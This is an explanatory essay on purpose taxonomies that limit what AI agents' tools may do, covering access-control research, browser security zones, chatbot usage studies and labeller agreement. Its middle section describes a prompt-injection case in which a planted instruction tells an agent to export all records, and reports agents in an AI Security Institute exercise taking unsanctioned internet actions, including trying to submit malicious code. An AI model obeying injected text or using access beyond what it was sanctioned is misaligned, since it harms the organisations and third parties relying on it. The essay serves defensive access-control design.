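# Purpose taxonomies for AI agents and the assignment of requests to classes

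## What a purpose taxonomy is and what it controls

A purpose taxonomy for AI agents is a fixed list of the purposes an agent may serve and of what it may do for each. An AI agent is a large language model with tools, which are functions that fetch information or change something, such as reading an email or making a bank transfer. The user gives it a task in ordinary language, and a control program runs the model in a loop. At each step, according to *Sapien* (2026), the model receives the task and the history of tool calls so far, then either picks the next call or decides that the task is complete. Whoever deploys the agent has to decide which calls to allow, and a purpose taxonomy makes that decision depend on what the request is for.

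Suppose a company's finance chief tells an agent to assemble the board packet (the reports that directors read before a meeting), reconcile the final figures, and call back before releasing anything. A human assistant would know roughly what to do. The systems that guard the company's files cannot act on this request, because they check whether a particular caller may perform a particular operation on particular data, such as reading a forecast or overwriting a spreadsheet, and the request leaves most of that open. Assembling the packet means reading some finance records, but the finance chief has not said which. Reconciling might mean flagging two totals that disagree or changing one of them. "Releasing" clearly covers publication, but it is less clear whether it covers sending a draft to the outside auditor. The instruction to call back is a condition on a permission that nobody has yet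 written down.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a request as ordinary as "triage these tickets". The user has expressed a goal, but a machine can only check a tool call against explicit bounds on operations, objects, recipients and time. If nobody translates the goal into those bounds, the model does it by default each time it picks a tool.

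### From request to enforcement

A *purpose* is what a request or an agent's action is meant to achieve, as distinct from the action itself. The idea predates AI agents. Byun and Li's *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* defines a purpose as the reason for collecting or accessing data, and HL7, a body that sets standards for health records, defines "purpose of use" as the reason for performing operations on information. Both definitions concern data, so a definition for agents also has to cover sending, paying, deleting and anything else their tools can do.

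A *purpose taxonomy* is a fixed list of *purpose classes*, with their definitions and the relations between them. *Permissions* are the tools and data that an agent may use, and the actions it may take, while it handles a request in a given class. *Assignment* is the decision that a request belongs to a particular class.

Suppose the company's taxonomy has classes such as "board reporting", "payments" and "investor communications". Assignment places the board packet request in board reporting. The permissions of that class let the agent read this quarter's finance reports and forecasts, compare versions, read internal board papers and write to a draft packet. The agent may not publish, send anything outside the company or sign off final figures until the finance chief agrees, though a company might also grant these powers in stages. A component outside the model enforces the permissions by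 checking every tool call the model proposes against them. It allows a call to read the first-quarter forecast. It blocks a call to open the salary file, even though the finance chief has access to that file. It holds a call to email the packet to the directors until the conversation the finance chief asked for has taken place.

Each link can fail even when the others work. The request may be assigned to the wrong class, the class may carry permissions that are too wide, or a tool may reach the data by a route that the checking component does not cover. The early links are less developed. Surapani and colleagues find that existing credentials can carry structured facts about a task, but that the field has no widely adopted vocabulary for the purposes a human has approved. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent into use and is responsible for that use, therefore has to write its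 own vocabulary.

One rule limits the damage from a bad assignment. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, built a chain of this kind in which the system derives a short-lived certificate from each request, where a taxonomy would look up a class. They require that

P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a),

where u is the user's request, a is the application through which the agent works, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". The purpose of a request can take powers away from the agent and can never add any. An agent whose credentials do not reach the forecasts gains no access to them by landing in the board-reporting class. This is a real guarantee, but a modest one. As Zhu and Wang point out, an over-generous reading of a request can stay entirely within the agent's credentials and still go far beyond what the user asked for.

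### Purpose, role and tool permission

Most organisations already control access by role, attaching permissions to job functions and granting them to whoever holds the job. A role establishes who is asking for access but not for what purpose. A finance chief's role, for example, covers salaries and bank mandates, though the board packet requires neither. Byun and Li give the example of an email marketing team with two roles, analysts who may read customer profiles and writers who may read email addresses. The company wants only the people responsible for service updates to use customer data for that purpose. Neither role identifies those people, and granting the purpose to the whole team would include everyone else on it. Conversely, *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) notes that members of one role may serve different purposes, and *On the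 Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) notes that a person can act within a role but outside the purposes tied to it. For reasons like these, Masoumzadeh and Joshi's *PuRBAC* treats purpose as a separate entity from role in the access model.

Tool permissions determine only what an agent can call. *Contextual Agent Security* (Bagdasaryan, 2025) gives the example of deleting an email. The call is the same whether the aim is to clear out trash or to erase sensitive messages, but it may be appropriate in only one of those cases. Similarly, Databricks describes an agent that can both read a table and grant others access to it, and so can do both even during a job that requires only reading. Databricks recommends binding each session to a declared purpose and sells a product that does this, but its observation does not depend on the product. A role check does not take the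 current task as an input, so its result cannot vary by task.

In a workable system, the person must hold the right role, the tool must be available, and the call must fit the purpose.

### Why agents raise the question

Database researchers studied the concept of purpose for years, but most organisations saw little need for it because the purpose of conventional software is usually settled in advance. A payroll program runs payroll, and its author fixed the order of its operations in code. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) argues that agents differ because the user specifies a goal and the agent chooses the operations as it goes along. The paper describes an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally, or it can retrieve a broader dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. Even if both plans produce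 an equally good report, only the second gives company data to a third party, and the user chose neither plan. Completing the task therefore does not show that the agent stayed within what the user delegated.

The other half of the difficulty is that credentials are broad. Zhu and Wang consider an agent with four tools, which read, export, create and delete records. The organisation has good reason to grant all four, since different workflows need different ones. Then a user asks to see the records from the past period. That request justifies only reading, but the export and delete tools are still available. If a document that the agent opens contains a planted instruction to export everything (prompt injection), a check on credentials alone will allow the export because the credential is valid. This breadth is hard to avoid in general-purpose assistants, since their appeal is that one agent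 handles many kinds of task.

*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to contribute malicious code to a public software project. The agents didn't have to escape the test environment to do this, because they already had more access than their evaluators meant them to use. A hacking exercise is a poor guide to how often an office agent would take unsanctioned actions, and a purpose class would have helped only if somebody had attached narrower permissions to it. But the finance chief's agent, like the agents in the challenge, can do more than it was meant to do.

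### Permitted purposes and prohibited uses

Organisations can list either the purposes they permit or the uses they prohibit. Anything missing from the list is forbidden in the first case and allowed in the second, so the choice matters mainly for cases the drafters did not foresee.

Byun and Li combine the two. They arrange purposes in a tree, with general purposes above specific ones, and attach to each piece of data a set of allowed purposes (AIP) and a set of prohibited purposes (PIP). The purposes for which someone may use the data are then

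AIP↓ − PIP↕,

that is, the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree, minus the prohibited purposes and everything either above or below them. Take a company that allows every purpose except third-party marketing. A request to use the data for direct marketing succeeds. A request for "marketing" fails, because marketing sits above third-party marketing in the tree and would include it. Anyone who states a purpose too vaguely to rule out the forbidden part gets nothing. Where the two sets conflict, the prohibition wins.

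Byun and Li concede that the prohibited set is not strictly necessary, since a longer list of allowed purposes can always replace it. They keep it because it is compact and because a company sometimes needs a guarantee that a use will never happen. For example, a company may decide never to use the data of children under 13 for marketing.

The reverse rewriting does not work for agents. Knowing that the board-packet request is not fraud or any other prohibited use does not settle whether the agent may read the forecasts. Permissions have to be attached to permitted purposes, and a list of prohibitions does not contain any. So a purpose taxonomy that controls an agent has to be primarily a permitted list, with prohibitions that override it. Harmless requests that nobody foresaw will fit no entry on that list, so the deployer needs a way to handle them.

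A taxonomy of purposes may be purely descriptive. A researcher might sort a million conversations into classes such as writing and coding to learn how people use a system, without the classes affecting what happens to any conversation. HL7's *PurposeOfUse* list is instead used to govern access to records. It has 63 entries in a hierarchy, with seven branches directly under the root: marketing, operations, payment, research, patient requests, public health and treatment. HL7 defines these as reasons for which the security policy of the system that holds a record may permit an operation, so a code can determine whether access is granted.

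Classification errors matter more when a taxonomy sets permissions than when it is used to study usage. Mislabeling one conversation in ten may barely change a researcher's totals, since some of the mistakes cancel out, but mislabeling one request in ten means that a tenth of requests run with the wrong permissions. The two uses also need different categories. "Finance" is a sensible heading for a usage study but useless for permissions, because it groups the board packet with a wire transfer even though they need different permissions.

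### The comparison with browser security zones

Internet Explorer 4, which Microsoft released in 1997, did something similar with websites. It sorted them into five security zones, which Microsoft's *About URL Security Zones* defines as groups of web addresses with an equal level of permissions. The zones were the local machine, the local intranet, trusted sites, the internet and restricted sites. Lawrence (2020), in *Security Zones in Edge (and Chrome)*, counts more than 88 actions that the browser could check, such as running a script or sending a password. For each decision, the browser mapped the site to a zone and then looked up that zone's setting for the action. An administrator had about 440 settings to manage, however many websites there were, and templates filled in most of them. By default, trusted sites had the "Low" template of restrictions and restricted sites had the "High"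 one.

| Internet Explorer | Purpose taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Security zone | Purpose class |
| Mapping a site to a zone | Assigning a request to a class |
| A zone's settings for each action | The permissions of a class |
| Template, from Low to High | Permissions approved in advance for a class |
| Internet zone, which takes every unmapped site | A class for requests that fit no other |

The precedent is somewhat discouraging. Lawrence calls zones "problematic bug farms", and today's browsers rely mostly on explicit lists of sites. Chromium, the code base under Chrome and the current Edge, still uses zones by default when it handles downloads and when it decides whether to send Windows login credentials automatically. The Chrome team has planned more than once to remove these remaining uses, but gave up because corporate customers depended on them. Lawrence also grants that browsers lost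 something by moving away from zones, since customers keep asking for separate rules for their intranets.

Zones rank sites by trust on a single scale from Low to High, but purposes have no such order, so the analogy is looser than the table suggests. An agent preparing board reports needs to read widely and send nothing, while one answering customers needs to read narrowly and send constantly. Neither purpose is a more trusted version of the other.

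The larger difference is in assignment. Internet Explorer assigned a site by matching the text of its address and consulting network settings. Microsoft's *The Intranet Zone* gives the rules. The best known, the "dot rule", assigns an address to the intranet if its host name contains no full stop, as in https://team/. This rule is crude. It put the same page on the same machine in the intranet zone under the name "localhost" and in the internet zone under the number 127.0.0.1. If an insurer had bought the top-level domain "insurance" and put a public site at https://insurance/, every browser that applied the rule would have given the site intranet privileges. But an administrator could at least find such errors by reading the address and the rules.

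No such rule can sort requests. "Reconcile the final figures" may be part of preparing the board packet or closing the monthly accounts, and the finance chief could ask for the packet in many ways without using the word "board". A person or a model has to interpret the request. Zhu and Wang therefore distinguish the request as the user stated it, the system's interpretation of it, and the part of that interpretation that policy permits.

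Their tests show how much safety depends on the interpretation. When they supplied reference certificates, their combined measure of unsafe tool exposure fell from 1 to 0. When language models took part from end to end, no unsafe action ran to completion, but the system still accepted authority it should have refused at a rate of 9 to 27 percent. All of these cases were drafts that never executed. Zhu and Wang identify certificate precision as the main remaining bottleneck.

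## What counts as the purpose of a request

Suppose the finance chief's agent receives the request "Summarise the overdue invoices and chase the three largest debtors". Its subject is finance. The activity is summarising and then writing emails. The goal is to collect money that customers owe. The setting is work rather than private life, and the request affects other people, since three customers will get a demand for payment. All five descriptions are true, and any of them could reasonably count as the purpose. But the request's class, and therefore the agent's permissions, depend on which one is used.

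### Five ways to sort a request

The subject matter of a request is the easiest thing to identify from its wording, and it helps determine which data the agent needs. An agent working on invoices needs the invoice records and has no reason to open personnel files. Subject matter does not determine what the agent may do with those records, since reading, cancelling and paying an invoice all have the same subject.

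Classes based on activity translate almost directly into tools, because summarising takes permission to read and chasing takes permission to send. For the same reason, they add little to a list of tools. They don't distinguish summarising the invoices from summarising the salary file, for example, since both are the same activity.

Whether a request is for work or private use affects whose accounts and data the agent should touch, and a deployer may want to refuse all private requests. But nearly all requests within a company are for work, so a work class would include both preparing the board packet and running payroll, and no single set of permissions suits both.

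A request's effect on others matters most for preventing harm, since nobody can recall an email once a customer has read it. But the effect often depends on how the agent carries out the request, which nobody can know when the request comes in, as with Zhou and Zhang's two plans for the same report. It is therefore a poor basis for classifying requests, though a good condition to put on individual actions.

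The goal connects the data to the operations. Collecting overdue debts justifies reading the invoices and the debtors' contact details and sending those debtors a reminder, but it does not justify emailing anybody else. This makes the goal the best of the five bases for permissions, but nobody can observe a goal directly, and goals nest inside one another. The company collects debts to pay its suppliers, and pays its suppliers to stay in business, so at the broadest level every request has the same purpose. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* quotes a past Bank of America privacy policy that stated the purpose this broadly. It allowed employees to access customer information "for business purposes only".

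### An action as part of a plan

If purposes are goals, a deployer needs a way to tell whether an action serves one. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, address this problem for rules such as those in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, under which hospital employees may use medical information for treatment but not for gossip. In their 2011 report, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, they criticize earlier enforcement methods for assuming that actions were already labelled with their purposes and for offering only intuition as a guide to labelling them. They propose instead that an action serves a purpose when it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose.

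The same action can have different purposes depending on what came before it. The report's main example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. The physician sends a patient's record to the practice and says the purpose was diagnosis, but an auditor suspects the motive was profit. If the record already contains an X-ray that the practice can analyse, sending it may lead to a diagnosis. If the physician sent the record before taking the X-ray, the practice could do nothing with it, so the transfer cannot have been for diagnosis.

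Tschantz and colleagues exclude *redundant* actions, even when they are steps on the way to a diagnosis. Suppose the X-ray shows the problem so clearly that the physician can diagnose it unaided. Sending the record is then redundant, because the physician would still reach the diagnosis if that step were removed and everything else stayed the same. They do not require an action to be necessary, because a physician who must consult one of two equally good specialists does not need either one in particular, yet the consultation is for diagnosis. The plan does not have to succeed either, since a test that finds nothing was still for diagnosis.

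To make this precise, the report uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. The value of following a plan σ from a situation q is

V(σ, q) = r(q, σ(q)) + γ Σ t(q, σ(q))(q′) · V(σ, q′),

where σ(q) is the action that the plan prescribes in q, r is a score for how well that action serves the purpose, t gives the probability of each next situation q′, the sum runs over all of these, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later results count for less. Each purpose has its own r. An action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan that makes V as high as possible for that purpose and contains no redundant steps.

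Suppose a doctor asks a clinic's agent to draft a repeat prescription, and the agent opens the patient's record. For treatment, the best plan is the one most likely to produce a safe prescription. With invented numbers, that chance is 80 percent if the agent drafts without the record and 99 percent if it checks the record for allergies first. For marketing, the best plan is the one most likely to sell the patient a knee brace, and that chance is 1 percent if the clinic sends an advertisement without using the record and 5 percent if the agent reads the diagnosis first. The best plan for either purpose includes opening the record, so the log shows the same call in both cases, and nobody can tell from that call alone which purpose it served.

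The agent's next call may make the purpose clear. If the agent adds the patient's address to a mailing list, that step cannot be for treatment, because it does not make the prescription any safer. There would also have been no reason to open the record if the doctor had pasted a complete and current allergy list into the request, because the prescription would have been 99 percent safe without the record.

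As the example suggests, the test is much better at ruling purposes out than at confirming them. The auditor can conclude that an action was not for treatment if no optimal plan for treatment contains it, but an action that does appear in such a plan may still have been for something else. A deployer has one advantage over the hospital auditor, who has to infer motives from actions, because an agent begins with a request. Once somebody has assigned that request to a class, the remaining step is to check whether each tool call belongs to a plan for that purpose.

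I don't expect anyone to run this check literally, because it requires a model of everything the agent could do and a numerical score for every purpose, which no ordinary office has. It also assumes that the agent plans rationally. If an agent opens the same file twice by mistake, the second reading is harmless, but by the strict definition it serves no purpose. *Privacy through Accountability*, an overview of the researchers' wider programme, describes an algorithm that checks audit logs for compliance with privacy rules. The algorithm handles conditions about time automatically but leaves conditions about purpose for somebody to check by other means.

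Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt offer a definition that is easier to check. They identify a purpose with a business process, so a company can audit its use of data against a model of how its processes exchange data. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* keeps the planning definition but similarly represents each purpose as a workflow, a set of tasks in a required order. Completing the workflow counts as achieving the purpose. The system checks that the user may perform the action on that data for that purpose and can still complete the workflow. This works well for the monthly accounts, which run the same way every time, but less well for an agent that chooses its own steps, because nobody has written the workflow down. The planning definition is still a useful guide to drafting classes for such an agent's requests, because a class should permit the steps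 that a sensible plan for its goal would need.

### Four ways to sort a million messages

Researchers who study chatbot use have had to choose between these bases. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model labelled the messages, so no researcher had to read them. For each message, the model also received the ten preceding messages, because a message such as "10 more" means nothing on its own.

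The table shows how four of their schemes label one of their own sample messages, "rewrite this HR complaint". The work label comes from the instructions to the model. The other labels are based on the published definitions, and the last is a best guess.

| Scheme | Classes | Largest shares of messages | "Rewrite this HR complaint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work or non-work | 2 | Non-work 73%, work 27% (June 2025) | Work |
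| Topic | 24, in seven groups | Practical guidance 29%, writing 24%, seeking information 24% (mid-2025) | Editing or critiquing provided text, in the writing group |
| Intent | 3 | Asking 49%, doing 40%, expressing 11% | Doing |
| Work activity | 332, plus "ambiguous" | Getting information 19% (a broader group of activities) | Probably an activity under documenting and recording information |

All four labels are reasonable, but a deployer who had all four would still not know what to permit, because none of the schemes records the sender's goal. The message might come from an employee with a grievance against a manager, or from a personnel officer tidying up a case file. The officer's agent may have good reason to open the manager's file, but the employee's agent has none.

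The topic scheme mixes subjects, such as cooking, with activities, such as translation. Under OpenAI's published instructions, the model picks the "capability" that the user wants, so two requests on the same subject can fall into different classes. A runner who wants the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon is seeking information, while one who wants a personal training plan is after practical guidance. Requests on the same topic can also differ in intent. Advice on recovering from a sports injury counts as asking, but a recovery plan to print out counts as doing.

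Whether a request is asking or doing does not determine whether the agent needs permission to read or to write. "Rewrite this email to make it more formal" is doing, but the agent can carry it out without opening any files. The agent does need the salary records to answer "What does each of our directors earn?", which is asking.

These schemes work well enough for studying usage, and OpenAI was still reporting work and topic shares for messages from September 2026. But those figures exclude enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the 2025 study covered only consumer plans, so both sources are weak evidence about what people ask agents to do at work.

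### How far people agree

Chatterji and colleagues accept that they never observe what a user intended. They compared the model's labels with human labels on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and report that the two correlate highly. They also got similar results when they let the model answer "uncertain". These results are reassuring only to the extent that people agree with one another, because where they disagree there is no single human label for the model to match.

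The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items two labellers agree on, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The correction for chance can be large. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers independently judged whether chatbot conversations had ended with the task completed, partially completed or not completed. They agreed on 62 percent of labels, but kappa was only 0.25. These figures imply that p_e, the agreement expected by chance, must have been about 0.49. It would have been 0.33 if either researcher had used the three labels equally often, so both must have leaned towards the same one. Their agreement was therefore 13 percentage points above chance, out of a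 possible 51.

Those labels concern success rather than purpose. Agreement is better for topic. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study of people seeking advice from chatbots, two people labeled 100 prompts. They agreed on 76 percent with seven topics (kappa 0.72) and 73 percent with 25 topics (kappa 0.70). More than tripling the number of topics lowered agreement only slightly, although 100 prompts are too few to measure a small difference.

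Work and personal requests are even easier to tell apart. For *When Less Is More* (2026), three people sorted 1,000 queries into clearly work-related, weakly work-related and personal, and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87 (a version of kappa for more than two labellers). They had information about each user's job, which must have helped. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, compared a model's labels with hand labels on 194 conversations and found a kappa of 0.82 for work, coursework and personal use. The researchers had first dropped the ambiguous cases, so this figure somewhat overstates agreement.

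People are much worse at judging the manner of a request. For *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people labelled each of 100 messages as collaborative (the user was working with the model) or directive (the user was giving it orders).

| Basis | Classes | Who was compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting (*When Less Is More*) | 3 | Three people | 0.87 |
| Setting (*How People Use ChatGPT*, 2026) | 3 | Model and hand labels | 0.82 |
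| Topic (*How You Ask Shapes What You Get*) | 7 | Two people | 0.72 |
| Topic (same study) | 25 | Two people | 0.70 |
| Manner (*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*) | 2 | Three people | 0.51 |

The studies used different messages and different labellers, so readers should not put much weight on the exact order. Still, people agree most about the setting, which is the least useful basis for permissions inside a company. None of these figures measures agreement about the user's goal, so a deployer who builds classes on goals should have two people label a sample of real requests before attaching permissions to those classes.

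### Requests with several purposes

Some disagreement comes from careless labelling or vague definitions, but some comes from requests that have more than one purpose. The four-country study also sorted conversations into asking, doing and expressing. Human annotators agreed with only 35 percent of its model's "expressing" labels. In most of the rest, people wanted an answer or a piece of work and also talked about themselves, so any single label would leave out part of what they were doing.

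*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* also treats multiple purposes as a difficulty for its theory. Most people pursue several purposes at once and choose a plan that serves as many of them as possible. For example, a physician who refers a patient to a private practice may want both the diagnosis and the fee. A single plan can then contain actions for different purposes, and it is not always possible to tell which purpose each action served. The paper attributes this difficulty partly to the limited understanding of how people plan.

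When the class decides permissions, putting a request with two purposes in both classes can give the agent too much access or too little. For example, a finance chief's request to "Finish the board packet and send investors the published results" belongs to both board reporting and investor communications. Board reporting lets the agent read confidential forecasts but not send anything outside the company, while investor communications lets it send documents outside but read only published ones. If the deployer combines the permissions, the agent can read the forecasts and email them to investors, which neither class allows. If the deployer keeps only the permissions the classes share, the agent can do almost nothing.

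Splitting the request and running each part under its own class is safer, provided the part that sends email has no access to what the other part has read. This works here because the two jobs are separate. It works less well for "Use the forecasts to write a letter to investors", because the letter draws on the confidential material. Splitting that request doesn't remove the conflict, so a person has to decide what the letter may reveal.

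### Purposes that change during a task

A purpose can also change during a conversation, so researchers choose whether to label a single message, part of the conversation or all of it. A single message may be too short to interpret, and a long conversation may drift from one purpose to another. The ten messages of context in the ChatGPT study are an imperfect compromise. A blog post about that study, also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, reports that a model given the published instructions labelled an invented conversation non-work, although it was entirely about work until a casual remark at the end.

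*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) divides long conversations into blocks of, for example, 10 or 20 exchanges. A model labels each block that has one coherent topic, the researchers discard the rest, and the majority label is applied to the whole conversation. This is sensible for research but unsuitable for permissions, because a deployer cannot discard requests that wander off topic or rely on the majority label. If nine exchanges concern the board packet and the tenth asks for a bank transfer, the majority label would miss the transfer, which is the request that matters for permissions.

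An agent therefore needs a new assignment whenever the goal changes, and the old permissions should lapse when the new ones begin. If the finance chief moves on from the packet to a letter to investors in the same conversation, the agent can no longer open the forecasts, but their contents are still in the text the model receives at every step. To prevent this, the deployer has to start the letter in a new session or remove the forecasts from the old one.

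## Drawing up the classes

A deployer that sorts requests by goal needs a list of goals. It can derive this list from documents that describe the organisation's work or from requests people have already made. The two methods produce rather different lists, so it makes sense to use both.

### Starting from policies and job descriptions

To work from the top down, the deployer collects the organisation's policies, job descriptions and written procedures, and notes each recurring job, its goal, who answers for it, which records it needs and who receives the result. Jobs with the same goal become one candidate class. In the finance chief's company, the month-end checklist would yield a class for the monthly accounts, the timetable of directors' meetings would yield one for board reporting, and the credit policy would yield one for debt collection.

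The same documents name the records and the recipients, so much of the work on permissions is then already done. The method also catches important but rare jobs that logs can miss. Three months of logs may contain nothing about the annual audit, and a new agent has no logs.

Official descriptions of occupations are a poor guide to what people ask an AI to do. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 105,000 conversations with M365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's assistant for office workers. They took their classes from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves, which also supplied the 332 work activities in OpenAI's study. Only 169 of the 332 each made up at least 0.05 percent of the activity in the conversations.

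The mismatch persists within a single industry. Job data for banking imply 238 activities, and 140 of them, such as negotiating contracts, did not appear in Copilot use. Those 140 make up an estimated 36.6 percent of the industry's work. In all three industries that Counts and colleagues compared, editing takes up a far larger share of Copilot use than of the work described in job data. They presume this is because people in many jobs edit documents, but few jobs list editing as a duty.

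A list built only from job descriptions would contain many classes that nobody uses, and its drafters might pay little attention to the one that people use most. Unused classes do no harm in a usage study, but in a list that sets permissions, each one adds another way that a misassigned request can be given permissions it should not have.

### Starting from logged requests

The method from below begins with logs and groups similar requests together. Anthropic built a well-documented system of this kind, Clio, to study how people use its assistant Claude without having staff read the conversations. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), it works in five steps:

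1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into clusters by assigning each one to the nearest of *k* centres, moving each centre to the middle of its cluster, and repeating.
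3. A language model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
4. The system groups the clusters into a hierarchy, with a few dozen broad categories at the top and thousands of narrow ones at the bottom.
5. An analyst explores the result on a map.

Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81. The deployer still has to choose what counts as a purpose, because the clusters depend on what the model is asked about each conversation in the first step. Asking for the topic produces clusters of subjects, while asking for the task produces mostly clusters of activities. A deployer who wants classes based on goals has to ask what the user was trying to achieve.

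In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94 percent into the right broad category, against 5 percent for random guessing. This is a good result, but the test was easier than classifying real requests. A model had written the conversations from a list of categories, so each had a correct answer, which real requests often lack. Tamkin and colleagues warn that clusters can duplicate one another, that labels can be too broad, and that the method works poorly on rare topics. They treat the output as a starting point that needs checking before anyone bases a decision on it.

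The weakness with rare topics matters a good deal for permissions. To protect privacy, Clio discards any cluster that comes from only a few accounts. In the finance chief's company, only one person asks for the board packet, so a system with that safeguard would delete board reporting from the list. The company could turn the safeguard off, but the cluster would then amount to a record of what the finance chief does. Adding such classes top-down is simpler.

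Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and in spring 2026 it let three outside institutions run studies with it. Each study used about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic excluded conversations from its Team, Enterprise and API customers, as it had for the results published in 2024. The published clusters are therefore weak evidence of what employees ask a company's agent to do.

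### What a ready-made list hides

Adopting somebody else's categories could save a deployer effort, but it would miss some topics. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, September 2026) gives an idea of which ones, because it applied both a fixed list and clustering to the same conversations. Its 1,252 participants, recruited in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through the paid online piecework site Clickworker, donated their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. A model sorted these into OpenAI's 24 categories. For each country, an algorithm also grouped the conversations into 500 small clusters, which the researchers merged into 36 to 53 topics.

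Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, at 7.2 percent of conversations. Health and wellness was the largest in India (8.0 percent) and Brazil (9.2 percent), and current affairs was the second largest in Nigeria (7.0 percent). Ways of earning money online made up nearly 6 percent in both India and Pakistan. OpenAI's categories group most of these topics under broader headings. For example, they include translation but do not record the languages, and "practical guidance" covers questions about both symptoms and religious practice.

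Not every discovery of this kind calls for a new class. An agent needs the same permissions to translate Urdu as to translate French, so a separate class for Urdu would achieve nothing. Health questions do call for a separate class, because an agent that answers them may need medical records that no other sort of guidance requires.

Clusters also depend on whose requests are included, so office workers would have produced different ones. The participants do online piecework, and the researchers think it plausible that this inflated the topics about earning money online.

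They also depend on when the requests were made. The study compared the first three active months of 449 users with their last three, typically 20 months later. The share of conversations labelled "expressing", in which users share feelings or reflections, rose by 13.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 12.0 to 15.3). It rose for 81 percent of these users, so the trend is not due only to new kinds of user arriving. The model overused this label, so the true share is lower than the labelled share, and the true rise may be smaller too.

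Adding a class for self-expression would be a mistake, because one of the researchers read 400 conversations containing self-expression and found that nearly all of them also contained a request. One user listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. For the purpose of setting permissions, that is a health question, however much the user says about themselves.

### Combining the two lists

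Counts and colleagues combined the two methods to draw up a second set of classes for Copilot, this time for what users intend. They ran TnT-LLM on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. TnT-LLM is a program that uses language models to generate a taxonomy from text. Microsoft's product managers supplied another set of categories so that the list would suit Copilot. The merged list has two levels. For example, "content refinement" contains "editing text".

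The researchers then added the list to a language model's instructions and tested the model on labelled conversations. They kept adding examples of correct and incorrect labels as long as the model improved on one set of conversations without getting worse on another. When they used the resulting instructions to classify 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026, two classes, information inquiry and content refinement, accounted for almost 60 percent. About 8 percent were ambiguous or fitted no other class.

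The product managers' contribution probably mattered. When the researchers mapped their classes to OpenAI's, about a third of the information-seeking prompts were about the user's own company. People have little reason to ask a public chatbot such questions, so the researchers probably wouldn't have created a class for them from WildChat alone. Permissions matter for these requests because the answers are in internal files.

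Using WildChat is the weaker half of the method. The researchers may have turned to this public collection because nobody at Microsoft could read the Copilot conversations. But Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat contains many requests to write prompts for image generators, and such requests are not typical of office work.

A deployer also cannot fix this just by adjusting the proportions. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to tell which of two public collections a conversation came from, using only the user's side of it. The classifier was right 78.7 percent of the time for WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots. Chance would give 50 percent. When they selected conversations so that both collections had the same mix of topics, functions, follow-up patterns and lengths, it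 was still right 74.9 percent of the time. In two other comparisons, this matching lowered accuracy by 3 and 6 points.

Two groups of users can thus look identical in every category and still write recognisably different requests. Suh and Chang do not show that the remaining differences concern purpose, and some may only concern phrasing. But phrasing also matters if a model learns the classes from examples written by internet users and then has to classify requests from, say, a company's accounts department. A deployer should use its own logs once it has them, and rely on public collections only until then.

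### Apple's closed list

Apple runs a fixed list of this general kind on its devices. Developers use its App Intents framework to describe what their apps can do, so that the Siri assistant can do it for the user. To be understood by Siri, an action generally has to match a schema, which is a standard definition such as "create an email draft", and Apple groups the schemas into domains. Apple's *App schema domains* currently has 23:

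| Group | Domains |
|---|---|
| Work with Siri and Apple Intelligence (13) | Audio, calendar, camera, clock, files, mail, maps, messages, notes, phone, photos, reminders, system and in-app search |
| Serve one specific feature (2) | Assistant, visual intelligence |
| Work only with the Shortcuts app (8) | Books, browser, journaling, presentation, reader, spreadsheet, whiteboard, word processor |

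Developers cannot add to the list. An Apple engineer confirmed this and explained why in *Questions for App Intents & Siri Q&A*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Because Apple defines every schema, the system can ask for confirmation before an action that has side effects and apply the right rules when the device is locked. If developers wrote their own definitions, Apple would have to trust each of them to declare side effects honestly.

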